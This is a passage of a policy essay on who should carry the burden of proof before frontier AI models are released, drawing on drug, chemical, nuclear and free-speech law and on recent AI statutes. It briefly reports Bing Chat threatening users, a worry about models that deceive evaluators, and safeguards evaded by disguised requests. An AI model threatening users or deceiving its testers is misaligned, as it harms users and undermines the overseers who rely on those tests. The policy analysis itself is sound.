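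*H* is a net figure because Kaplow subtracts the benefits a harmful act would have brought from the harm it would have done. It must also reflect the chance that a dangerous model leads to disaster. If one dangerous model in 50 does, *H* is about a fiftieth of the harm from the disaster.

The formula sets a standard but does not determine who has to meet it. In Kaplow's analysis, the default outcome is "immaterial" except in ties. Suppose one rule lets a developer release Model M only if the developer shows a 99% probability that the model is safe, and another lets a challenger stop the release by showing a 1% probability that it is dangerous. On the same evidence, both rules lead to the same decision. Putting the burden on the challenger is lenient towards developers only if the challenger also has to meet a high standard, although people tend to think of it as lenient in itself.

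Who carries the burden still matters when evidence is missing, because somebody has to gather it and pay for it. The size of *H* is therefore a reason to set a demanding standard of safety, but whether the developer or the challenger should carry the burden depends more on access to evidence and on incentives.

### What happens when H is disputed

| Loss from deploying a dangerous model, compared with blocking a safe one | Deploy only if the probability of danger is below |
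|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 9.1% |
| 100 times as large | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.10% |
| 100,000 times as large | 0.001% |

Suppose Model M has passed a good test and everyone agrees that *p* is now 2.4%. A decision-maker who thinks *H* is ten times *B* should release the model, and one who thinks *H* is 100 times *B* should not, even though they agree about all the evidence. Another test would settle their disagreement only if it moved *p* below 0.99% or above 9.1%.

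A decision-maker who is unsure about *H* should average the possible losses, not the thresholds. If *H* is equally likely to be 10*B* or 1,000*B*, its average is 505*B* and the threshold is about 0.2%. Averaging the two thresholds would give 4.6%, more than 20 times too high. A serious chance of a very large loss therefore lowers the threshold much more than an equal chance of a moderate one.

This reasoning breaks down if *H* is infinite, because the threshold is then zero and no evidence could justify a release. Critics raise a similar complaint about the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity suspected of causing severe public harm until its supporters show that it is safe, regardless of what the public loses by waiting. The principle gives about the same answer as the formula when *H* is enormous and *p* is not negligible, but it is far too strict for a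 model that could do only modest harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against applying the principle to AI. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the two consider estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes an exact figure. But the same lack of data would prevent a developer from showing that *p* is below 1%, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses if nobody can estimate *p*.

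*B* is also open to dispute. A refusal is rarely permanent. If it means three more months of testing, *B* is the value of having Model M three months earlier. That value could still be large if the model would speed up medical research, but it is much less than the value of having the model at all.

### Reasons to put the burden on the developer

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the main risks from advanced AI and set an acceptable level for each. A developer would then have to show that it keeps every risk below that level. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. In the formula, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the catastrophe is about 100,000 times as bad as losing the model's benefits. The paper doesn't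 derive its figures this way or specify whether they apply per year or per model.

In the online forum post *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) argued that developers should bear the burden. Akash objected to model testers' habit of assuming that a model is safe if they find nothing wrong. The post and its comments cover most of the arguments that people still use.

**The developer holds the evidence.** Akash expected outside auditors to have less money, less experience with language models and less access to the newest ones. Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence about a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Outsiders can test the outputs of a public model, but they can learn little about the rest without the company's help.

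One commenter replied that nobody, including the developer, knew what a proof of safety would look like. If officials applied the rule literally, it would ban AI development. If they didn't, they might accept a document thousands of pages long, or proof of something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by fast.ai, similarly argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm, so the only way to rule out misuse of an AI model is to stop people from using it directly. The insiders who kept full access would have an enormous advantage over everyone else.

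Akash answered that requiring evidence of safety is different from banning development. Wasil and colleagues also require a risk to be below a limit, not zero, which deals with the pen example. But the rule is a ban in practice if no developer can meet the limit. Tests alone are unlikely to establish a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a highly capable model, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A strict limit could therefore keep some models off the market for years. That may be the right result if the risk really is too high, but supporters of the rule should admit that it is likely.

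Another commenter agreed with Akash but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because "proof" suggests certainty. They expected a company to report that it had made a certain amount of effort to find problems and had found none. Legal proof does not require certainty either, but a rule could still give the developer only the burden of production and leave the burden of persuasion on the challenger. This seems fairer to developers, since they can always report what they did. But it would also let a developer release Model M after a weak test, unless the challenger could prove that the model was dangerous.

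A third commenter worried about fixing the kind of evidence too early. If regulators relied on outsiders testing a model's behaviour, companies might work on passing those tests instead of training models that do not deceive. Catching a deceptive model could be harder than avoiding one. Akash replied that developers should be allowed to use other evidence, including arguments about how they trained the model. Only developers can supply such evidence, which is a good reason to give them at least the burden of production.

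**The developer profits.** A company that profits from a release while others bear most of the risk will tend to release too readily. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that developers can push the risks of their products onto others unless the law makes them liable for the harm they cause.

The formula shows how large the gap can be. Suppose *H* is 100*B*, but the company earns only half of *B* and can lose no more than 5*B* before it goes bankrupt. It would gain from releasing Model M whenever *p* was below 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or 9.1%, while the threshold for society as a whole is 0.99%. The company could therefore be honest about the evidence and still want to release a model too dangerous for society.

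The Institute's preferred solution is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A developer should still find it profitable to build a model that is expected to do more good than harm, and nobody has to prove anything before release. This works for harms that a company can pay for, but the company in the example cannot pay 100*B*, so liability would not close the gap. Requiring developers to show safety before release makes most sense for harms too large to compensate.

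Critics also object that large companies can afford compliance and small ones cannot, so a rule aimed at companies with a strong profit motive could protect the biggest of them from competition. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs much less than restrictions on what a company may do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. This reply is weaker than it seems, because those are the large companies that can afford to comply.

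A better reply is to limit the duty to models that cost more than a certain amount to train, which exempts most small companies. Casper and colleagues accept that cost is a crude measure of risk but defend using it for paperwork requirements, where a mistake only leads to unnecessary forms. They think a rule that blocks a release requires weighing benefits and drawbacks more carefully.

**The harm may be irreversible.** A developer whose release is blocked can return with better evidence, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Akash compared the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with getting safe AI "a few years or decades earlier". On this view, *H* is permanent and *B* is only a delay.

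A good safety record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the same part on earlier flights that returned safely, and Feynman pointed out that those returns did not guarantee the next flight would be safe. If a developer's last five models did no harm, that is some evidence that the sixth will be safe, but not much if the sixth is far more capable.

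A commenter on Akash's post feared that strict rules would stop a responsible company from building the most advanced AI first and let a less responsible one take the lead. This objection works only if blocking the responsible company makes things worse, for example by sending its customers to a company with poorer safeguards. If a rival would release an equivalent model anyway, blocking Model M prevents less harm, but the public also loses fewer benefits, so *H* and *B* shrink together and the threshold stays the same.

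If the rule covers every developer, a careless company should find it harder to meet than a careful one. But the rule cannot reach some companies, such as foreign ones. Kaplow assumes that the state can enforce a prohibition perfectly and at no cost, which is unrealistic for software that crosses borders.

### Reasons to put the burden on the challenger

The basic argument for putting the burden on the challenger is that people are ordinarily free to do what the law does not forbid, so anyone who wants to stop them has to give a reason. In another forum discussion in 2023, a critic of Akash's position added that putting the burden on developers is circular, because it requires inventors to prove that AI is safe on the assumption that it is dangerous, which is the point in dispute. The critic thought that the same rule would have stifled many earlier technologies.

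Putting the burden on the developer requires only some reason to think that *p* might be above the threshold, such as a previous model that came close to a red line. It does not require assuming that Model M is dangerous. If there is no reason to think *p* might be that high, the critic's objection is reasonable.

Another participant replied that manufacturers of houses, bridges, electronics and toys already have to ensure that their products are safe, and that excusing the people best able to demonstrate safety would create a bad incentive. This is true, but engineers know what makes a bridge safe. The commenter who described Akash's rule as a ban had argued that requiring proof of safety works when people understand which products are safe, and that people lacked this understanding for AI.

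Forgone benefits are another reason to put the burden on the challenger. The victims of a dangerous model would be easy to identify, while people whom a blocked model would have helped may never know it. Officials who expect blame for disasters but not for delays will tend to refuse deployment too often. Commenters on Akash's post made this complaint about the US drug regulator, and one preferred aviation as a model for AI. The usual reply, which is right in principle, is that a decision-maker should count *B* properly when setting the threshold, but an official who fears blame may not do so. With the burden on the challenger, the official at least needs evidence before refusing.

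Requiring the challenger to produce evidence also protects developers from arbitrary decisions. If the developer carries the burden, an official can refuse a release by claiming not to be convinced, when the real reason might be to protect a competitor or punish a company that criticised the government. Written reasons, a right of appeal and numerical limits like those of Wasil and colleagues would make this harder. But estimating whether a risk is above or below 1 in 100,000 takes so much judgement that a biased official could still use the number to justify a refusal.

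### Free speech and the censor's burden

In US free-speech law, this fear of officials led to a rule about who carries the burden. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a film approved by a board of censors before showing it. The Court held that states could still require approval in some form, but that the censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is not protected speech.

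*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the First Amendment would affect a law that requires government approval before a developer releases a model. If the First Amendment covers the model, the approval system is a prior restraint, which is a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. The paper lists four safeguards that such a system would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A statute that required the developer to prove safety could be unconstitutional because it would lack the last safeguard.

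Whether the First Amendment covers a model is uncertain. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to train models, since engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with one another, but probably not the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine rather than express ideas between people. The clearest precedent on software comes from a 1990s dispute over an encryption program, and it is not binding.

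Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's outputs, at least when a person uses the model to say something, partly because listeners have rights too. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or model outputs are protected.

Even if the First Amendment applies, the government may not have to carry the burden. The *Freedman* safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the licensing system "content-neutral", meaning that it does not single out particular ideas or topics. Mark and Scher think a release rule could be classified either way. A test for dangerous conduct might count as neutral, but a test for biological weapons instructions depends on the content of the text.

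The Court has also relaxed *Freedman* for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about permits for sexually oriented businesses, O'Connor's lead opinion did not require the city to carry the burden of proof in court. She reasoned that a cinema might give up on a single film, but a business that needs a licence to operate has every reason to sue. An AI company with a valuable model seems more like the licence applicant, since it would also have a strong reason to sue.

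If the government bore the burden, it would not necessarily have to prove that Model M would cause a catastrophe. For a rule based on content, it would have to show a compelling interest and a restriction closely fitted to it. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They think the spread of biological weapons would fit this precedent well, but that some judges may find the loss of human control over AI too speculative. A government with the burden could therefore still block a model that is unlikely to cause a disaster, much like the challenger who needs to show only a 1% probability of danger.

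### Demands for evidence before regulation

Putting the burden on developers normally requires a law, and some people would also put a burden of proof on whoever proposes that law. Casper and colleagues collect several examples. In 2024, members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

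Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that a high standard of evidence for regulation delays the rules that would produce it. After Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help someone win a lawsuit against the company. If officials need evidence before they can require disclosure, and companies disclose little until someone requires it, officials may never get the evidence.

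Casper and colleagues also compare these demands with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The history shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that the calls about AI are one, and people with a financial interest can still be right.

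Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which costs little and will produce better evidence.

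Critics object that reporting duties may lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Their answer is mostly convincing, although officials can also misread a report or use it selectively.

This argument supports giving the developer a burden of production. It does not establish that the developer should carry the burden of persuasion, because a law that bars Model M until its developer proves it safe is a substantive rule.

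## Who must prove what for drugs, chemicals and nuclear plants

Legislators assigned the burden of proof for medicines, industrial chemicals and nuclear plants long before frontier AI existed, and they chose differently in each field. Some of these rules are decades old, so there is evidence about their drawbacks and the harms they prevented.

### Drugs

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture for safety, and no law required a test. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with reports of its safety tests before selling a new drug. The application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected or extended the period to a maximum of 180 days.

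The FDA could refuse a drug if the tests did not show that it was safe, so the company formally carried the burden of persuasion. But if the agency did nothing, the drug was released by default.

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of this arrangement. William S. Merrell, a drug company, applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's examiner, found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell then withdrew its application. But the burden applied only to sale, and Merrell had already given about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed research. Some American children were born with the defects as a result.

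Under the U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company may not sell a new drug until an approval is in effect. The Food and Drug Administration has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, but the company can no longer sell the drug just because the agency misses that deadline. The amendments also let the agency require reports of animal tests before a company tries a drug on people.

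The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell. The company must also produce "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. This standard is strict about the kind of evidence but fairly lenient about how convincing it must be, because it requires only that experts could reach that conclusion, much as a judge at summary judgment asks what a reasonable jury could find.

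After approval, the FDA must withdraw a drug if new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". The agency therefore needs new evidence, but it doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The same rule would be useful for AI models whose risk rises after release. If Model M looked safe at release but new evidence made its safety doubtful a year later, a challenger who had to prove danger would lose, but under the drug rule that evidence would be enough to take the model off the market.

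The FDA also has its own version of summary judgment. Its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* require a company that wants a hearing about a drug's effectiveness to submit adequate and well-controlled clinical studies, with their protocols and raw data. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Gasch describes how the agency rejected the drug Cothyrobal without a hearing because its maker had submitted no such study. The Supreme Court approved this kind of procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* in 1973, 13 years before *Celotex*, though it found that Hynson itself had submitted enough for a hearing. A drug company has to meet a stricter test than Mrs Catrett, who could rely on an unsworn letter, because it can't get a hearing by submitting letters from satisfied doctors, however many it has.

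The new rule also covered drugs already on sale. The Court explained in *Hynson* (FindLaw) that the FDA had to withdraw earlier approvals if substantial evidence of effectiveness was lacking. Expert panels reviewed about 16,500 claims that companies had made for drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and found that 70% lacked such evidence. In one case (Justia), the maker of products containing citrus bioflavonoid submitted no qualifying studies, and the FDA withdrew the products' approvals.

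Those reviews support the 1962 amendments better than thalidomide does, since the FDA had stopped thalidomide under the old law. They show that many patients had been paying for drugs that nobody had shown to work, but not how many people the drugs had harmed.

The amendments reduced the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year in the decade or so before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the amendments harmed consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases would have. The law did not cause all of the fall, because drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness, though the decline there was less steep.

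Delay can also lead to deaths, but it is hard to say how many. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that the FDA was too slow to approve beta-blockers, which European doctors already gave to heart patients. He estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year. British doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use.

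A regulator can reduce delay without shifting the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

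### Chemicals

For industrial chemicals, Congress adopted the default it had abandoned for drugs. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency did not act in time. The company had to submit any safety data it already had but did not have to generate new data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data.

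The EPA could order tests, but generally only by making a formal rule, after finding that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". The agency therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require companies to produce more. The Act did have a separate route for chemicals made in large quantities, though, and in 1988 an appeals court accepted that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion. Even so, each rule took years to make. About 62,000 chemicals were in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. Companies also had a reason not to test voluntarily, since a bad result would give the agency the evidence it lacked.

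An outside challenger to Model M would face the same circular problem if it had to show that the model was dangerous before getting access to it, because it would need access to show this.

The EPA could lose in court even with good evidence of harm. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future ones, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban.

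The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the Act required the EPA to have substantial evidence that the risk was unreasonable and to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would address it. The court found that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly considering the options in between. It also faulted the EPA for not examining the dangers of substitutes, such as whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would have more accidents. Some parts of the ban were very expensive relative to their benefits. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

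The EPA proved the fact that most people would consider decisive but lost on the other elements. It did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act until 2019. A challenger with the burden of proof could lose in the same way if the law required it to show that no milder measure than withholding Model M would work.

In 1980 the Supreme Court had put a similar burden on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the Benzene case. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The Court rejected this approach by five votes to four.

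Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". He suggested that a one in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance might well be. OSHA could make cautious assumptions when interpreting the evidence. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this rule makes workers bear the risks that science cannot yet measure.

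OSHA made the calculation and adopted the same limit again in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, a far greater risk than Stevens had required it to show. Because OSHA had to meet this burden, it justified the limit much better, but workers remained exposed while it did so. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure above the stricter limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

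In 2016 Congress rewrote the chemicals law. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company may start making it, and must restrict the chemical if there is too little information to judge it. The agency can order tests without first finding a risk. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to consider costs only when it chooses a remedy, not when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still has to show the risk.

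In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that US companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Opponents challenged the ban in the same appeals court that had struck down the earlier one. In 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan within weeks.

Changing the default for new chemicals has created a queue. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. Before 2016 a company could start production if its review was late, but now it must wait. A law that kept Model M off the market until an agency approved it would cause similar delays unless the agency had enough qualified reviewers.

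The European Union requires more data from companies. Article 5 of REACH, its 2006 chemicals regulation, is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it, and must supply more test data as the tonnage rises.

For most substances, companies carry only a burden of production and do not have to prove safety. The agency checks that every registration is complete but reviews the quality of only some. To restrict a registered substance, the authorities must show that its risk is unacceptable. The burden of persuasion falls on the company only for certain substances "of very high concern", such as some carcinogens. The company must then show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

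Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under REACH, giving regulators far more information than the EPA obtained under the 1976 Act, but much of it is poor. German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the registrations they had examined for high-volume chemicals did not comply with the rules. A law that made AI developers file test results would have the same weakness if nobody checked the quality of the tests.

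### Nuclear plants

Nobody may operate a nuclear power plant in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the NRC's *Rules of General Applicability* (2004), the applicant ordinarily carries the burden of proof in a licensing hearing, so by default the plant gets no licence if the applicant proves nothing.

Outsiders who want a hearing, such as local residents, must show that the licence would affect their interests and submit at least one "contention", a specific dispute with the application. They must state the issue, explain its basis, and show that it matters to a finding the NRC must make. They must also cite the facts or expert opinions they rely on and identify the part of the application that is wrong or missing. Together, this information must show a "genuine dispute" on a material issue.

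That phrase is close to the wording of Rule 56, but a nuclear objector must meet the test at the start, before the applicant has to disclose any documents to it, whereas Mrs Catrett had a year. The objector can read the application, which is normally public apart from sensitive parts. Outsiders usually have less than that for an unreleased AI model. Failing the test is also less serious for the objector than losing at summary judgment is for a plaintiff. The objector loses its hearing, but the applicant does not automatically get its licence, because the NRC's staff must still review the plant's safety.

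The Supreme Court upheld an early form of this threshold in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), in an opinion by Justice Rehnquist, who later wrote *Celotex*. Part of the case concerned two reactors that the Consumers Power Company wanted to build at Midland, Michigan. A local group complained that the regulator had not considered energy conservation as an alternative. The regulator replied that the group had not supported the questions it raised, and that objectors had to offer enough to make reasonable minds inquire further.

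An appeals court thought this was too much to ask of outsiders, because the agency had its own duty to examine alternatives. The Supreme Court disagreed without dissent. Rehnquist wrote that an agency need not discuss "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man", and that objectors must make their concerns clear to the agency when they take part. The objection that Model M might have some unknown ability would fail that test.

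The Court also held that judges generally may not make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Congress and the agency therefore mostly decide whether an objector can question witnesses or obtain documents.

Consumers Power abandoned the largely finished Midland nuclear plant in 1984, after the ground under some of the buildings sank. The objection about energy conservation had not stopped the project. A threshold for objections can only screen the problems that outsiders raise, so the applicant and the regulator still have to look for the rest.

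The NRC is now speeding up its hearings. Its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called for a hearing to start as soon as practicable after the agency admits a contention, instead of after its staff finish their review. It also called for objectors to present more of their evidence at the outset. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final rule, in force since 3 December, kept the earlier start, dropped the demand for more evidence at the outset, and did not raise the standard for contentions. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the standards applicants must meet have not changed.

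Objectors used to have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They now have 45 days in most licence renewals and 30 in the simplest cases, which makes the same burden harder to meet, especially for volunteers who have to find an expert.

The NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year. It expects to grant about 60% of them, and only about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. Gayed reports that the NRC estimates the new rule will cut what all sides spend on contested cases from $59.9 million a year to $46.5 million. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says hearings have sometimes led to long disputes with little bearing on public safety. The threshold clearly removes many objections, but these figures do not show how many of them were sound.

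### What carries over to AI

The drug rule is workable because companies, doctors and regulators largely agree on what a successful trial looks like. According to the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a clinical investigation is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or biased observation. A trial of whether Model M helps novices build a biological weapon could do the same, but it has no accepted endpoint (the outcome a trial measures). A heart drug trial can count deaths, but testers can't let novices build a weapon to see whether they succeed, so they have to measure something else, such as how experts rate the novices' plans.

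Substitute endpoints can mislead even in medicine. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that were a warning sign of sudden death. In a large trial, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Researchers found the mistake because they could count deaths. Nobody could make the equivalent check for Model M without risking the catastrophe.

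Drug trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 patients with no cases. The FDA can accept this uncertainty because the patients expect some benefit, and because it can withdraw a drug when reports of harm come in. But a single catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill many people who never used it, before anyone could withdraw the model.

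Nuclear regulators work with very small probabilities. Wasil and colleagues cite a requirement that a reactor's expected frequency of core damage be below once in 10,000 years. No company can run a reactor long enough to test this directly, so engineers list the ways a reactor can lose its cooling, estimate from operating records how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, and combine the figures. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts, provided the failures are independent.

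This method needs records of past failures and a nearly complete list of the routes to an accident. Even nuclear engineers' lists have had gaps. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In the accident, a valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

The developer of Model M has much less evidence to draw on. It can test how often a safeguard misses a dangerous request, but the failures of different safeguards may not be independent, because one new way of disguising requests could get past several at once.

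A more modest nuclear rule would be easier to borrow. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may now use test data from government demonstration reactors. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and must still show that the new plant meets every requirement. A similar rule for AI could require a developer that relies on tests of an earlier model to list what has changed in Model M and explain why the old results still apply.

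## Who must prove what under AI laws and bills

Today a developer may release a frontier AI model unless somebody stops it, and industrial chemicals were regulated in much the same way under the 1976 Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal the nonprofit published on 4 December 2026, notes that no US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. California and the European Union require developers to produce evidence, but developers there can release a model without first convincing a regulator. The leading proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model, and they differ mainly in how much the government would have to prove and to whom.

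### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it uses and how it decides whether to deploy. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

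The developer of Model M therefore has a burden of production, but it chooses the tests and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the model is safe. It could publish the result of one weak test and release Model M the same day. It could also report that Model M had crossed a threshold and release it anyway, as long as its framework allowed that. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but proving that Model M is dangerous would not be enough. The attorney general would have to prove that the developer broke one of its duties, for example by publishing nothing, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own framework.

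SB 53 gets much of its force from requiring companies to follow their frameworks, but this also creates a bad incentive to promise less, because a company that promises less has less to prove. If a company promises to withhold a model unless it can rule out dangerous capabilities, it takes on the burden of persuasion, and California can hold it to that promise.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) examines SB 53 a year after it passed. Policymakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, since they may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting. SB 53 is meant to address this by requiring companies to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies can verify their claims. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument for process rules.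 But Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, SB 53 will have the same weakness as REACH, under which much of the data companies filed was poor.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would still have had to prove a violation in court, but that would have required proving the model's danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the prohibition with duties much like California's. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law, SB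 315, which Singer and colleagues describe as likewise inspired by SB 53.

Many advocacy groups think disclosure is not enough. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies (2026) argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and independent auditors to check every advanced model, since neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own commitments. This is a fair criticism of SB 53 as a safeguard, but a weaker one if SB 53 is meant to collect evidence for a stricter law.

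### The European Union's presumption of risk

The EU AI Act places a heavier burden on developers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that create "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The presumption stands unless the provider offers "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. The Commission needs no evidence about the model beyond the amount of computing used to train it. The provider carries both burdens on this issue and is also the party asking for a decision, as in the fourth case for Model M. But it is asking only for an exemption from extra duties, and it may still sell the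 model if it loses.

Those extra duties are to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies by other adequate means.

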